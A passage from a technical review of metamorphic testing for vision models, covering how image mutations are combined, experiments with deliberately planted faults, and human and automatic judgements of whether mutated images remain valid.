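The program can discover features that nobody put in the tree, such as teal cars. It doesn't use a numerical fitness score because it is meant to narrow down which features cause the failures. The paper doesn't compare the program with random search or another search method.

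One of the systems was a driving network trained in a simulator. Turning the vehicle in front green made the network break the rule against accelerating in 39.7% of tests. Turning it blue did so in 11.3%, and changing it to a truck in 10.5%. Replacing the background caused failure rates of 63.7%, 90.3% and 85.6% under three other driving rules, but no failures under the remaining four. Mozumder and colleagues left those four cases out of further analysis, so their average failure rate of 16.3% overstates how often such edits cause failures.

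According to an automatic check, the rules still applied to 93.4% of the edited images on average. For the rule that the car should accelerate at a green light when the road ahead is clear, the figure was 84.3% for images with new backgrounds. Even if every image that failed this check also caused a violation, the violation rate among the rest would be (63.7 − 15.7) / 84.3 ≈ 57%, so missing traffic lights can't explain most of the violations.

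However, the check covers only the conditions named in the rule. One rule forbids steering left from the leftmost lane, but steering left would be correct if a new background included a left-hand bend. The editor may also have changed the simulator's look across the whole image, which would turn a background test into a style test. Failure rates fell sharply when the search moved from whole backgrounds to narrower features, which would fit that explanation.

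None of these four searches could choose from every family:

| Search | Families available | Most effective choice | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spieker and Gotlieb | Pixel, geometric | Upside-down flip; rotation for detection | Random choice, exhaustive search |
| Mzoughi and colleagues | Pixel | Not reported | Gradient attacks |
| Yousaf and colleagues | Geometric, some pixel | Scaling, alone or with histogram equalisation | Random search |
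| Mozumder and colleagues | Semantic, including weather | New backgrounds | Nothing |

The two searches that mixed pixel and geometric mutations favoured geometric ones, but their pixel options were few and mostly mild. A search that included blur and contrast changes at full strength might have given a different result.

### Several mutations at once

Early tools restricted how mutations could be combined. Xie and colleagues limited DeepHunter to one affine change because several are more likely to make an image meaningless. *DeepEvolution* (2019) also allowed only one affine mutation, applied after a series of pixel mutations. MetaVLM can combine four geometric changes, but restricts them to narrow ranges so that the image still makes sense.

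MetaVLM's random baseline is the best evidence on whether combinations help, because it used every number of mutations equally often. The table gives the percentage of its tests that ended in a violation:

| Mutations applied | CLIP, 1-point change | CLIP, 3-point change | BLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.9 | 1.8 | 37.8 |
| 2 | 63.7 | 5.2 | 47.4 |
| 3 | 75.2 | 9.4 | 51.4 |
| 6 | 91.7 | 22.7 | 58.8 |

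If each mutation had an independent 37.8% chance of making BLIP fail, combining six would make it fail in 94% of tests. The actual figure is 58.8%, which suggests that the same fragile photographs fail under many of the mutations, so adding mutations mostly repeats failures already found. For three-point changes in CLIP's confidence, the actual figure is more than twice the roughly 10% expected under independence, probably because small shifts in confidence add up. Each added mutation also makes the total change more severe, so neither result proves that combinations expose a special kind of fault.

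SeFaR's results are also mixed. Under the leftmost-lane rule, changing the lighting caused failures in 29.1% of tests and changing the traffic light pole in 26.7%. Changing both caused failures in 51.3%, close to the 48% expected if the two changes acted independently. Green trucks caused fewer failures (25.5%) than green vehicles in general.

*VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) directly tests for interactions between mutations, although it pairs an image mutation with a reworded question or caption. It runs the model on the source input, with each mutation alone and with both together. It counts a joint failure only if the model handles each mutation correctly on its own.

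Such a failure can occur even when the effects of the two mutations simply add up. Suppose the model scores the right answer 3 points above the nearest alternative, and each mutation alone cuts this margin to 1. Each mutation removes 2 points, so together they should reduce the margin to 3 − 2 − 2 = −1, and the model should fail without any interaction between them. Among the joint failures for which the model's scores were available, only 16.5% went beyond what addition predicted.

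*Object-based Metamorphic Testing through Image Structuring* (2020) reports 89.39% more misrecognised images from "composite" testing than from image-based mutations alone. An increase was almost guaranteed, because the composite set essentially pools the image-based tests with the object-based ones rather than applying both types of mutation to the same image. The result still suggests that a tester gains from using both types.

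### Invalid images among the results

A search can return many invalid images even if it rarely makes them. Suppose a program tries 1,000 mutated images, of which 20 are invalid and all 20 cause violations. If 8% of the 980 valid images also cause violations, that adds about 78, so the 2% of images that are invalid cause about 20% of the violations. The invalid share can grow further if the search makes new candidates from images that caused violations.

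Dola (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, found that three test generators without a validity check all produced significant numbers of invalid inputs. Those inputs also inflated coverage, the usual measure of how much of a network the tests have exercised, so a search that maximises coverage can favour invalid inputs, just as one that maximises violations can.

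VLTest filters out edits that seem likely to change the right answer, then uses a separate vision-language model to judge every apparent failure. Of 148,314 apparent failures, the judge confirmed 81.7%. In 14.8%, the right answer had changed despite the filtering, and most of the remaining 3.5% were unusable inputs or correct answers in different words. Depending on the model and task, the judge confirmed 86.3% to 91.6% of apparent failures from image mutations alone, but only 75.0% to 83.0% when the text had changed too. People who reviewed a sample of the confirmed failures agreed with the judge on roughly nine in ten.

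The judge sees the output of the model under test only after deciding whether the right answer still holds for the mutated image, so a striking mistake can't influence that decision. A search could use the same check inside its loop and give invalid images no reward, as SegRMT does for images with a low PSNR, but every candidate would then need a judgement.

Guided search may not be worth that effort. Duan and colleagues compared their tool, VLTest, with two older searches, giving each the same number of runs and applying the same filters. The older searches used the model's scores to guide them toward mistakes, while VLTest ignored the scores and worked through its edits in a fixed order. VLTest still found 1.8 to 2.5 times as many confirmed failures, so the choice of mutations probably mattered more than the guidance.

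## Experiments with faults planted on purpose

A search that returns 500 violations may have found 500 faults or the same fault 500 times, and the tester can't tell how many others it missed. To find out, the tester can combine metamorphic testing with mutation testing, planting known faults and counting how many each change to the images reveals. If ten copies of a program ("mutants") contain one fault each, and blurring the images exposes four of them, blur has a "mutation score" of 40%. *Metamorphic Coverage* (2025) describes mutation testing as a way to judge the quality of a metamorphic relation. The tester can also run the relation on the fault-free original to measure how often it raises a false alarm.

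Planted faults can be coding errors, such as reading the labels from the wrong column of a file, or learned weaknesses, such as recognising wolves by the snow around them. More training photographs would help with the learned weakness but not with the coding error.

### Relations that change the training images too

In *Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing*, Dwarakanath, Ahuja and colleagues looked for coding errors in two image classifiers. Most metamorphic tests give a mutated image to a finished network, but these researchers tested the training program. They changed all the training and test images in the same way, trained a new classifier and compared it with the old one. If the images are rotated, the new classifier should do as well on them as the old one did on upright images, because it has seen only rotated images.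 The test therefore doesn't check whether a classifier can cope with rotation.

One classifier was a support vector machine (SVM), an older method that draws boundaries between classes, here for handwritten digits of 8 by 8 pixels. If the tester scrambles the 64 pixels in the same order in every image, a person can no longer read the digits, but the SVM should return exactly the same scores. This is because the SVM uses the images only through a function K that compares two of them at a time. In the simplest version,

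K(x, y) = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + x₆₄y₆₄

and scrambling only changes the order of the terms. Another version uses K(x, y) = exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), which depends on the differences between pixels, so adding a constant to every pixel of every image has no effect. Any change in the scores above 0.000001 counted as a violation.

The other classifier was a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. Convolutional networks rely on neighbouring pixels, so instead of scrambling the images, the researchers swapped the colour channels, or rotated and transposed the images. For each change, some set of weights would give exactly the same answers as before. If red and blue are swapped in the images, for instance, swapping the weights for red and blue cancels the change. But training starts from random weights and improves them step by step, and it may not reach that set, so the results should be similar but not identical. The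 researchers calculated the standard deviation of the test loss, a measure of error, across the versions and reported a fault if it exceeded 9. With the correct code it never exceeded 4.8.

Exact equality returns when the tester multiplies a test image by a positive constant k, because this ResNet first subtracts each image's mean μ and divides by its standard deviation σ:

(kx − kμ) / (kσ) = (x − μ) / σ

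Because the constant cancels out, an ordinary contrast mutation can reveal a learned weakness in this network only if clipping destroys some of the picture. If the output changes without clipping, the code has a bug.

A tool called MutPy planted the faults by making small changes to the code. It produced 459 faulty versions of the ResNet program, but all but 16 were excluded because they crashed, didn't affect the output or only altered settings such as the learning rate. In one of the 16, a minus sign replaced a plus, so training rewarded large weights instead of penalising them.

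| Change to the images | New training needed | Expected result | Faults caught (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or transpose | Yes | Nearly the same | 6 |
| Swap colour channels | Yes | Nearly the same | 4 |
| Multiply by a constant | No | Exactly the same | 2 |
| Normalise in advance | No | Exactly the same | 1 |
| All four relations | | | 8 |

The relations missed all four faults that altered the network's architecture. A network with a slightly wrong architecture can still learn, and it probably learns about as well from rotated images as from the originals.

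For the SVM, the relations caught all 12 planted faults, which brings the published total to 20 of 28, or 71%. But those 12 are the same six faults planted in two versions of the SVM, and all six made the program read its labels from the wrong column. Scrambling the pixels was enough to catch them all because it put a different pixel in that column. Counting each fault once gives 14 of 22, or 64%. The 50% for the ResNet better indicates how well the method catches varied faults. That figure also depends a little on the threshold, because two of the eight faults caught had a standard deviation of 9.1 and a threshold of 10 would have missed them.

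### Statistical tests for random training

Dwarakanath and colleagues fixed the random seed, the number that determines a program's "random" choices, so that training would give the same result every time. This worked on ordinary processors but not on graphics processors, which most developers use. Even with a tenth of the CIFAR-10 images, each training run took about 10 hours, and the study used 163 days of computing time.

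Rehman and Izurieta (2025), in *Testing convolutional neural network based deep learning systems*, tested two networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, without removing the randomness from training. Training such a network twice on the same images may produce different answers for a borderline X-ray, so one changed answer doesn't prove that the code is wrong. Statistical metamorphic testing therefore compares groups of networks. They trained 30 networks on the original X-rays and 30 on the changed ones, then checked whether the groups differed by more than chance would explain.

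Suppose 25 of the first 30 networks and 23 of the second 30 diagnose pneumonia in a patient. A chi-square test gives 0.42, far below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level, so the relation holds. The researchers also compared the two groups' majority votes and the average probability each group gave to the diagnosis. The probabilities carry more information than the labels because they would show every network's confidence falling from about 75% to 53%, even though no label would change.

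They planted 103 faults, of which 14 were usable, seven in each classifier. The table gives the number caught out of seven:

| Change to all X-rays | Classifier 1, majority vote | Classifier 1, probabilities | Classifier 2, majority vote | Classifier 2, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight blur | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Flip along one axis | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Flip along the other axis | 1 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
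| Small rectangle near the edge | 4 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Half-turn | 0 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Scattered dots | 3 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Slight sharpening | 1 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| All seven relations | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The paper's headline figure of 85.71% is six faults detected out of seven. The fault that went undetected in both classifiers made every trained network give every X-ray the same label with the same probability, so no change to the images could affect the output. Comparing the outputs with the correct labels would reveal the problem immediately. Of the 624 test X-rays, 390 show pneumonia, so a network that always outputs "pneumonia" is right only 62.5% of the time.

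The table doesn't support a ranking of families. In the second classifier, the flips and the half-turn caught four to six faults by probability, and the pixel mutations caught three or four. In the first, the two families did about equally well. With seven faults, catching one more raises the detection rate by 14 percentage points.

Some of the catches may also be false alarms. A majority vote can flip by chance when the 30 networks split 16 to 14. For the second classifier, scattered dots caught five faults by vote but only three by probability, so at least two of the five were caught without a significant change in the average probability. The significance tests can also raise false alarms, because Rehman and Izurieta apply them to each X-ray separately. At the 5% level, a fault-free classifier would appear to fail on about 31 of the 624 X-rays. Since some relations missed several faults,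 the study probably used fewer X-rays or a stricter rule, but the paper doesn't specify one.

The researchers checked that the changes had no significant effect on the overall accuracy of the fault-free classifiers. But they don't report those classifiers' results for individual X-rays, which would have given the false-alarm rate. They recommend more training runs to catch more faults, which is sound when a relation is exact. But blurring removes detail, so a correct classifier may become slightly less confident, and with enough runs the test will detect that drop too.

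Every extra relation requires another 30 trained networks, so Rehman and Izurieta looked for the smallest set that would catch the same six faults. Their algorithm starts with the relation that catches the most faults, then repeatedly adds the one that catches the most remaining faults. If two relations tie but catch different faults, it tries both and keeps the shorter list. This happened with the label counts for the first classifier, where starting with the rectangle led to three relations and starting with a flip led to two. With probabilities, one relation was enough for each classifier, and the small rectangle worked for both. This would reduce the number of networks to train from 240 to 60. However, the algorithm chose and evaluated the relations on the same seven faults, so the shorter list may do worse on new ones.

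### Weaknesses planted by biased training

Learned weaknesses are harder to plant because there is no line of code to alter. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021), in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, planted them by further training ImageNet classifiers on a few hundred deliberately biased photographs. In one case they labelled every castle or palace "palace" if the sky was clear and "castle" if it was cloudy. They then checked on separate photographs that the network had learned the bias.

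Their mutations are latent edits with the image generator BigGAN, which builds a picture in 18 layers. The early layers mostly determine the objects and their arrangement, and the late ones add edges and colours. The tool generates an image of a palace, then makes small changes to the output of the first six layers until the classifier labels it "castle" with high confidence. The correct label should still be "palace", and in an earlier experiment people agreed that the original label still applied to about 80% of such images. The tester doesn't have to guess the weakness in advance, because the tool can change any property that BigGAN has learned, including shape, position, texture and colour.

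For each of eight biased networks, the researchers generated 200 images, half in each direction, and looked at what had changed. An image counted as revealing the fault if the sky had clouded over when "palace" became "castle". The last column below is inferred from the faults, since the paper didn't test these mutations.

| What decided the label | Images that revealed it, by direction (%) | Simpler mutation that should reveal it |
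|---|---|---|
| Wolf on snow, husky on grass | 68 and 36 | New background |
| Palace under clear sky, castle under cloud | 67 and 73 | New sky |
| "Screen" if on, "monitor" if off | 48 and 32 | None obvious |
| Screwdriver sloping down, pen sloping up | 21 and 9 | Left-right flip |
| Mug with handle on right, cup with handle on left | 15 and 16 | Left-right flip |
| Alp in strong colours, volcano in dull ones | 94 and 88 | Weaker or stronger colours |
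| German shepherd with tongue in, golden retriever with tongue out | 25 and 34 | None obvious |
| Orange with leaves, lemon without | 69 and 11 | Painting over the leaves |

Dunn and colleagues give existing methods a detection rate of 0%, a figure they argued for but didn't measure. Their argument is convincing for pixel changes too small to notice, which can't make a sky cloudy or move a mug's handle. They also apply it to fixed mutations such as artificial fog, where it seems too strong. For example, flipping a photograph of a mug moves the handle to the other side, so a network with the planted bias should change its answer almost every time. The generator did worst on the two faults that a flip should catch most easily.

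The researchers also knew which feature to look for. A tester who didn't know about the handles might not notice that they had moved in 15% of the images. As a further control, the researchers could have made the same edits for an unbiased network, because clouds might appear in some castle pictures anyway.

To compare their method with small pixel changes, they measured how far each of 1,000 edits moved the pixels. All 1,000 exceeded the usual limits for pixel attacks, so an attack that respects those limits could not have produced the images. That doesn't rule out both methods exposing the same weakness, so the researchers also tried the failing images on two networks trained to resist pixel attacks:

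| Images originally made to fool | Right answers after pixel changes (%) | Right answers after generator edits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4 | 56 and 53 | 27 and 24 |
| ResNet50 | 36 and 32 | 25 and 22 |

Training against pixel attacks evidently helped less with the generator's edits, which suggests that the edits exposed different weaknesses. But if the edits had changed the true label of a fifth of the images, even a perfect network would score only 80% on them. Correcting for this by dividing by 0.8 raises 27% to 34%, still far below 56%. For the images made to fool ResNet50, the same correction raises 25% to 31%, only five points below the score for pixel changes, which makes that half of the evidence weak.

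### Do planted faults resemble real ones?

Planting small faults rests on two old assumptions about software: competent programmers write nearly correct programs, and tests that catch simple faults also catch most complex ones. Panichella and Liem (2021), in *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?*, argue that neither carries over easily to neural networks. A person writes the training code, but an optimisation routine sets the weights, and it won't duplicate a layer as some fault-planting tools do. Biased data can do great harm even when no single photograph is wrong. Dunn and colleagues planted biases of this kind, although theirs were much cleaner than most real ones.

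Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, measured the resemblance. They collected 86 real faults together with their fixes and planted artificial faults in the fixed versions, either in the code and data before training or in the finished network. They trained each version five times and recorded which test inputs it got wrong when the fixed version got them right. For each test input, let p be the share of runs in which the planted fault causes such an error, and r the share for the real fault. Two scores compare them, with sums over all test inputs:

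coupling = Σ min(p, r) / Σ p

overlap = Σ min(p, r) / Σ max(p, r)

Suppose p is 0.8, 0.4 and 0 on three test inputs, and r is 0.6, 0.6 and 1. The smaller of the two values on each input add up to 1.0. Dividing by the sum of p gives a coupling of 1.0 / 1.2 ≈ 0.83, and dividing by the sum of the larger values gives an overlap of 1.0 / 2.4 ≈ 0.42. The first two inputs would expose either fault, but only the real fault causes errors on the third.

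Faults planted before training were more realistic, with higher typical coupling for 56 of the 86 real faults and higher overlap for 64, counting ties in their favour. Most kinds had a median coupling above 0.5, but their median overlaps were only about 0.15 to 0.25. An input that exposes a planted fault therefore has a reasonable chance of exposing the real one, but many errors caused by one fault don't occur with the other. Resemblance was weakest for 19 faults in the training data, such as missing values and duplicates.

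This gives some support to the three experiments above, which all planted their faults before or during training. But Ahmed and colleagues used a tool that imitates mistakes reported by developers, whereas MutPy makes general changes to code. Ahmed and colleagues also compared errors on ordinary labelled inputs, so their scores don't show whether a metamorphic relation that catches a planted fault would catch the corresponding real one.

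Even the "real" faults are partly artificial. In *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2024) examined five collections, including three of the four that Ahmed and colleagues used. Only 47 of the 305 faults (15.4%) had realistic training data and matched the original report in their code, fix and training data. In one case, the people who built the collection didn't have the data for a network that predicted the toxicity of chemicals, so they made a new dataset by rearranging a list of target values from the report into eight columns. Planted faults that resemble this one may therefore be unlike those developers have to fix.

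### Families that still lack such a test

Pixel and geometric mutations have the most evidence from planted faults, but most of it concerns coding errors and metamorphic relations that require retraining. Ayerdi and colleagues are an exception, since they used darkened and mirrored images to look for planted faults in trained steering networks. The evidence on semantic mutations comes from eight weaknesses that Dunn and colleagues planted, but their generator could also move objects and change their colours, so the results can't be attributed to semantic mutations alone.

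No comparable test appears to exist for style transfer, generated weather or inserted objects. *AutoMT* (2025) tests driving models with new weather and added vehicles or pedestrians, but it measures the share of images that cause violations, which doesn't show how many faults were missed. *UAMTERS* (2026) plants faults in object detectors and counts a fault as caught if it significantly changes how often the detector misses objects or reports phantom ones. It uses these faults to score sets of test images, not to compare ways of mutating images.

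The eight biased classifiers would suit a comparison of all four families. A tester could apply flips, colour changes, restyling and new backgrounds to the same photographs, run them through each biased network and its unbiased original, and count the faults each family reveals. Flips should detect the mug and pen faults, and new backgrounds should detect the wolf fault. Restyling might detect the alp fault, since it changes the colours, but it would probably miss the fault involving the dog's tongue.

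## People judging whether mutated images are valid

Testers can measure how many faults a metamorphic relation misses by planting faults. To find out how many of the relation's violations are false alarms, they usually ask people whether each mutated image is still valid and still has the expected label.

A mutated image can be invalid because people can't recognize what it shows, or because they recognize something other than the original label. A handwritten 6 blurred into a grey smudge has the first problem, which less blurring would fix. A 6 turned upside down has the second, because it now looks like a clear 9. A limit on how hard an image is to see would not exclude the upside-down 6, since it is as legible as the original.

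### Five test generators and 220 judges

Riccio and Tonella asked 220 people on a crowdsourcing site both questions about images from five test generators of three kinds. Two generators change pixels. DeepXplore brightens, darkens or covers parts of the picture, and DLFuzz adds faint noise. Sinvad makes latent edits, as does Feature Perturbations, the method Dunn and colleagues tried on their biased classifiers. The fifth, DeepJanus, traces a digit as a set of curves, bends the curves and redraws the digit.

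Each generator produced 100 images of a handwritten 5, 100 of a 5 on a house-number plate and 20 of a pizza, all of which a classifier had mislabelled. The results therefore describe only violations, not all mutated images. Two people judged each image, and the researchers dropped any image on which the two judges disagreed. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of images judged valid, and the second is the percentage of those judged to have kept their original label.

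| Generator | Handwritten digits | House numbers | ImageNet pizzas |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore (pixels) | 81, 92 | 77, 79 | 90, 94 |
| DLFuzz (pixels) | 100, 99 | 96, 50 | 100, 95 |
| Sinvad (latent edits) | 100, 58 | 90, 9 | 60, 83 |
| Feature Perturbations (latent edits) | 99, 54 | 81, 46 | 100, 100 |
| DeepJanus (curves) | 100, 93 | 61, 9 | Not tested |

Latent edits almost never made a handwritten digit unrecognizable, but they turned it into a different digit more than 40% of the time. Sinvad did the same to house numbers on a larger scale. Its images looked like real plates, but one 5 had become a clear 1, and only about 6 of the 74 images that the judges agreed on were actual classifier errors. Riccio and Tonella suggest that Sinvad moves too far in the latent space, whereas Feature Perturbations stays within the range of values that occurred in training.

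People read only half of DLFuzz's valid house-number images as a 5, even though its noise is nearly invisible and too faint to redraw a digit. The original photographs were probably hard to read. They are only 32 pixels wide and often include a neighbouring digit, and the two judges agreed on only 68% to 76% of the mutated versions. Showing people the unmodified photographs as well would have separated the effect of the mutation from that of poor image quality.

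DeepXplore's brightness changes left some images almost completely white or black. Riccio and Tonella point out that such tools either set no limit on changes or limit each change separately, so small changes can add up to a ruined image.

### Fifteen generators built from three kinds of model

*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* compared 15 generators with the help of 364 judges, one generator for each pairing of three kinds of generative model with five tasks. The three kinds were variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a short list of numbers and rebuild it; generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to fool a discriminator; and diffusion models.

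Each generator started with 100 images, excluded those the classifier already got wrong, and altered the latent values of the rest until the classifier changed its answer. The table shows the results for the larger of two starting step sizes. The last three columns count the altered images that were valid and kept their label, out of the original 100.

| Task | Valid (%), autoencoder | Valid (%), GAN | Valid (%), diffusion | Usable, autoencoder | Usable, GAN | Usable, diffusion |
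|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 74 | 70 | 40 | 36 | 42 | 12 |
| House numbers | 39 | 36 | 23 | 8 | 15 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 31 | 32 | 62 | 4 | 5 | 37 |
| ImageNet teddy bears | 100 | 84 | 94 | 9 | 23 | 46 |
| ImageNet pizzas | 80 | 87 | 100 | 15 | 44 | 63 |

Validity was low for house numbers and highest for ImageNet, so it did not fall steadily as the pictures became more complex. The wording of the question may explain part of this. Judges of ImageNet pictures could choose "another real-world object", so nearly anything recognisable belonged to the domain, whereas a house number had to be one of ten digits.

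The classifier recognised 99 of the autoencoder's 100 handwritten digits but only 14 of its teddy bears, which left far fewer starting images. The 100% in the table is therefore based on 14 pictures. The diffusion models' advantage on photographs did not extend to digits. According to the paper's text, diffusion models produced up to 32 times as many label-preserving images as GANs on CIFAR-10, but its table shows 37 against 5, about seven times as many.

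These validity figures look worse than Riccio and Tonella's partly because images on which the judges disagreed are counted here as not valid. Counted the same way, Sinvad's 90% for house numbers would be 67%.

The paper also finds no clear evidence that a larger step harms validity. But the search doubles its step whenever it stalls and continues until the classifier's output changes, so a search that starts with small steps may end up just as far from the original image. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether more severe mutations are less likely to be valid.

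### Measuring how much change people tolerate

Lambertenghi and colleagues set their maximum severity by eye. A more systematic approach is to measure where people's performance starts to drop and require a vision system to work correctly on everything below that point. *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2020) proposed this rule, but used an image-quality formula in place of people. For one street photograph, Gaussian noise counted as invisible under the formula up to a variance of 0.067, but the object detector YOLO v4 changed its output at 0.001. It labelled a street sign as a traffic light, but also found a car it had missed in the clean picture.

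The formula seems to allow far too much change. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a variance of 0.067 means a typical change of 66 grey levels out of 255, which anyone would notice. If they run from 0 to 255, rounding would have removed the variance of 0.001, so it could not have affected YOLO.

In the follow-up study, *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) showed about 2,000 participants pictures for 200 milliseconds each and asked whether each one contained a car. They tested eight changes, including blur, noise, frost and brightness, using 1,000 pairs of original and changed pictures for each change. Five people judged each picture, and nobody saw two versions of the same picture.

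The same brightness setting can ruin a pale photograph and improve a dark one, so the researchers measured severity by its effect on the picture:

Δᵥ = 1 − VIF(x, x′)

Visual information fidelity (VIF) estimates how much of the visual information in x survives in x′. Δᵥ measures the loss, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it). Changes that are invisible or improve the picture have a Δᵥ of 0.

To estimate the limit, the researchers sort the pictures by Δᵥ, divide them into narrow intervals, smooth the results and look for the first interval in which people do significantly worse than on the originals. In an invented example, people get 95% of the originals right, and each interval contains 200 answers:

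| Δᵥ | Right answers (of 200) | Chance of doing this badly if nothing had changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.82 to 0.84 | 186 | About 13% |
| 0.84 to 0.86 | 180 | About 0.3% |

Luck could easily explain the drop to 186 but not the drop to 180, so the limit is about 0.84. This limit depends partly on the size of the experiment. With 2,000 answers per interval, the 93% in the first row would be a significant drop, and the limit would be lower.

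For frost, the measured limit was 0.84 for accuracy and 0.91 for consistency (whether people gave the same answer before and after the change). The limits for accuracy ranged from 0.48 for random colour changes to 0.98 for out-of-focus blur, so two mutations with the same Δᵥ may not be equally hard for people.

A network passes if its accuracy within the limit is no lower than on the originals, with 95% confidence. The classifier ResNet50 was right on 99.5% of the clean pictures and 99.1% of those with Gaussian noise. With a gap of 0.0045 and a standard deviation of 0.0061, the test gives

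0.0045 + 1.645 × 0.0061 ≈ 0.0145

The result has to be zero or less to pass, so ResNet50 fails. But a network with no gap at all would score about 0.0100 and fail too. With that much uncertainty, ResNet50 would have to do a full percentage point better on noisy pictures than on clean ones to pass, and it has only half a point left to gain. None of the 13 networks in the study passed with 95% confidence, but this is weak evidence of a fault because the test is so strict.

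### Whether machines should share human limits

Requiring a system to recognise whatever people can is reasonable when it takes over a person's job, even if, as Hu and colleagues accept, this standard may seem too hard for machines. A driver who can see a pedestrian through light frost expects the car to see one too. The standard is harder to defend if a network can recognise objects in images that people can't, because it then rules out tests that the network could reasonably face.

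Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, compared neural networks with 7,718 human participants on 14 image changes and 16 kinds of object. No network matched people's accuracy over the whole range from Δᵥ = 0 to 1, and the gap was largest for blur. But under Gaussian noise, the three best networks were more accurate than people once Δᵥ passed 0.85, and gave more consistent answers over the whole range.

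A picture can therefore still contain useful information after it has been mutated past the human limit. A wrong answer from the network is good evidence of a fault below the limit but hard to interpret above it, because some networks can still answer correctly there and nobody knows how much information remains. A limit based on 200-millisecond glances is probably too low, since a driver can watch a pedestrian for several seconds. But the limit is also an average over many pictures, so a small, distant pedestrian may no longer be visible in a photograph well within it.

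People and networks also differ in which changes affect them similarly. People's accuracy fell in much the same way under four types of noise, including Gaussian and uniform noise. Under heavy noise, networks performed better on uniform noise than on the other types. A tester could set one noise limit for all four types based on people's accuracy, but would still need to test the network on each type.

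### Automatic validators

Several tools are designed to predict how people would judge an image's validity. Riccio and Tonella tested two that train a variational autoencoder on the classifier's training images. The autoencoder should reconstruct unfamiliar images less accurately, so the tools reject any image whose reconstruction error is too large.

The two tools set that threshold differently. DAIV, which Dola developed with colleagues, compares the training images with a collection of unrelated ones, such as photographs of clothes for a digit classifier, and picks the threshold that best separates the two sets. SelfOracle uses only the training images. It fits a curve to their errors and lets the tester choose what share of normal images to reject, in this case 0.01%.

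The validators agreed with people on an average of 78% of images across both tools and all three tasks, which Riccio and Tonella call a good match. But people accepted most of the images, so accepting every image would have scored 88% by the same average. On ImageNet, the validators did accept every image, including the pictures from Sinvad that people saw as meaningless patchworks. The autoencoder had learned so many small details from varied photographs that it could rebuild almost anything.

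On DeepXplore's handwritten digits, the two validators did worse than chance. People judged 75 images valid and 18 invalid. Both validators accepted all 18 invalid images, and they rejected 65 and 60 of the valid ones. They measure whether an image resembles the training set, although useful test images often should not. Every training digit has a black background, so a slightly grey one was enough to make a digit too different from the training set.

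Newer validators compare the mutated image with its source. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) combines 13 measures of similarity, including VIF and the autoencoder's error, using a small classifier trained on images that people have already judged. The classifier labels the images it can classify with high confidence. People label some of the others, and the classifier is retrained with those labels.

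They tried it on photographs of power-line equipment from a South Korean company, SmartInside AI. The company had used InstructPix2Pix to add rain, fog and snow at three strengths each, to test its defect detector for Canadian weather. Two trained labellers looked for missing parts, distortion and invented objects. The company's experts then checked that the edits had not changed whether an insulator was cracked. Only 54.2% of the images were valid.

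With people labelling 19.5% of these images, the validator's final labels were 96% accurate. The human labels count as correct by definition, so the validator's own decisions were right about 95% of the time. On a second set, of tiny CIFAR-10 images from Hu and colleagues' experiment, people had to label 48.8% of the images to reach the same overall accuracy, and the validator's own decisions were right about 92% of the time. Accepting every image in that set would have given an accuracy of 80.7%.

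The individual measures' correlations with people's judgements show why the second set was harder. On the power-line images, the correlation was 0.70 for VIF and 0.78 for a comparison of features from a trained network. On the CIFAR-10 pictures, it was only 0.15 for VIF. The human limits also use VIF as their scale, so on small pictures at least, Δᵥ is a poor guide to whether people will recognise a particular image. The autoencoder's error had almost no correlation with people's judgements on either set (0.02 and −0.09).

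Like the PSNR limit, requiring similarity to the source can't guarantee a valid test. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) mixed the latent code of one class with that of a rival until a classifier changed its answer. It kept only images that stayed very close to the unmixed version, then asked two assessors, "Is this image a valid example of this class?" Depending on the settings, the assessors accepted 44% to 80% of the handwritten digits, 52% to 68% of the CIFAR-10 pictures and 88% to 100% of the pictures of clothes. Assessors could answer "no" to either a smudge or a clear picture of the rival class, and these figures don't separate the two.

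The setting that mattered most was truncation, which pulls each latent code w towards the average code w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

Setting ψ to 1 changes nothing, and smaller values give more typical but less varied images. For handwritten digits, the assessors accepted 11 of 25 images at ψ = 1, 20 of 25 at ψ = 0.6 and 17 of 25 at ψ = 0.5. With so few images, the small drop from 20 to 17 could be chance.

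### How each family goes wrong

It seems natural to expect pixel and geometric mutations to fail when they are too severe, and style and semantic mutations to fail when they change something by accident. People's judgements support part of this:

| Family | Expected problem | What people's judgements show |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Too severe | Strong support: white or black images from DeepXplore, and measured limits for many changes |
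| Geometric | Too severe, or objects leave the frame | Almost no evidence |
| Style | Accidental changes | Both problems in generated weather |
| Semantic | Accidental changes | Support from latent edits that changed the label; nothing on inserted objects |

Some of SmartInside AI's photographs with generated snow were invalid because the snow hid the equipment, and others because the image editor added nonsensical snowflakes. Ghobari and colleagues don't report how many images failed for each reason, so a tester can't tell whether a weaker snow setting or a better editor would help more.

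The 54.2% for generated weather and the 80.7% for pixel changes don't directly compare the two families, because the judges had very different tasks. Experts checked the weather images for cracked insulators. People shown the CIFAR-10 pictures only had to say "car" or "not a car" after a brief glance, and a guess would be right half the time. If they had recognised 61% of those pictures and guessed the rest, the result would have been about 80%.

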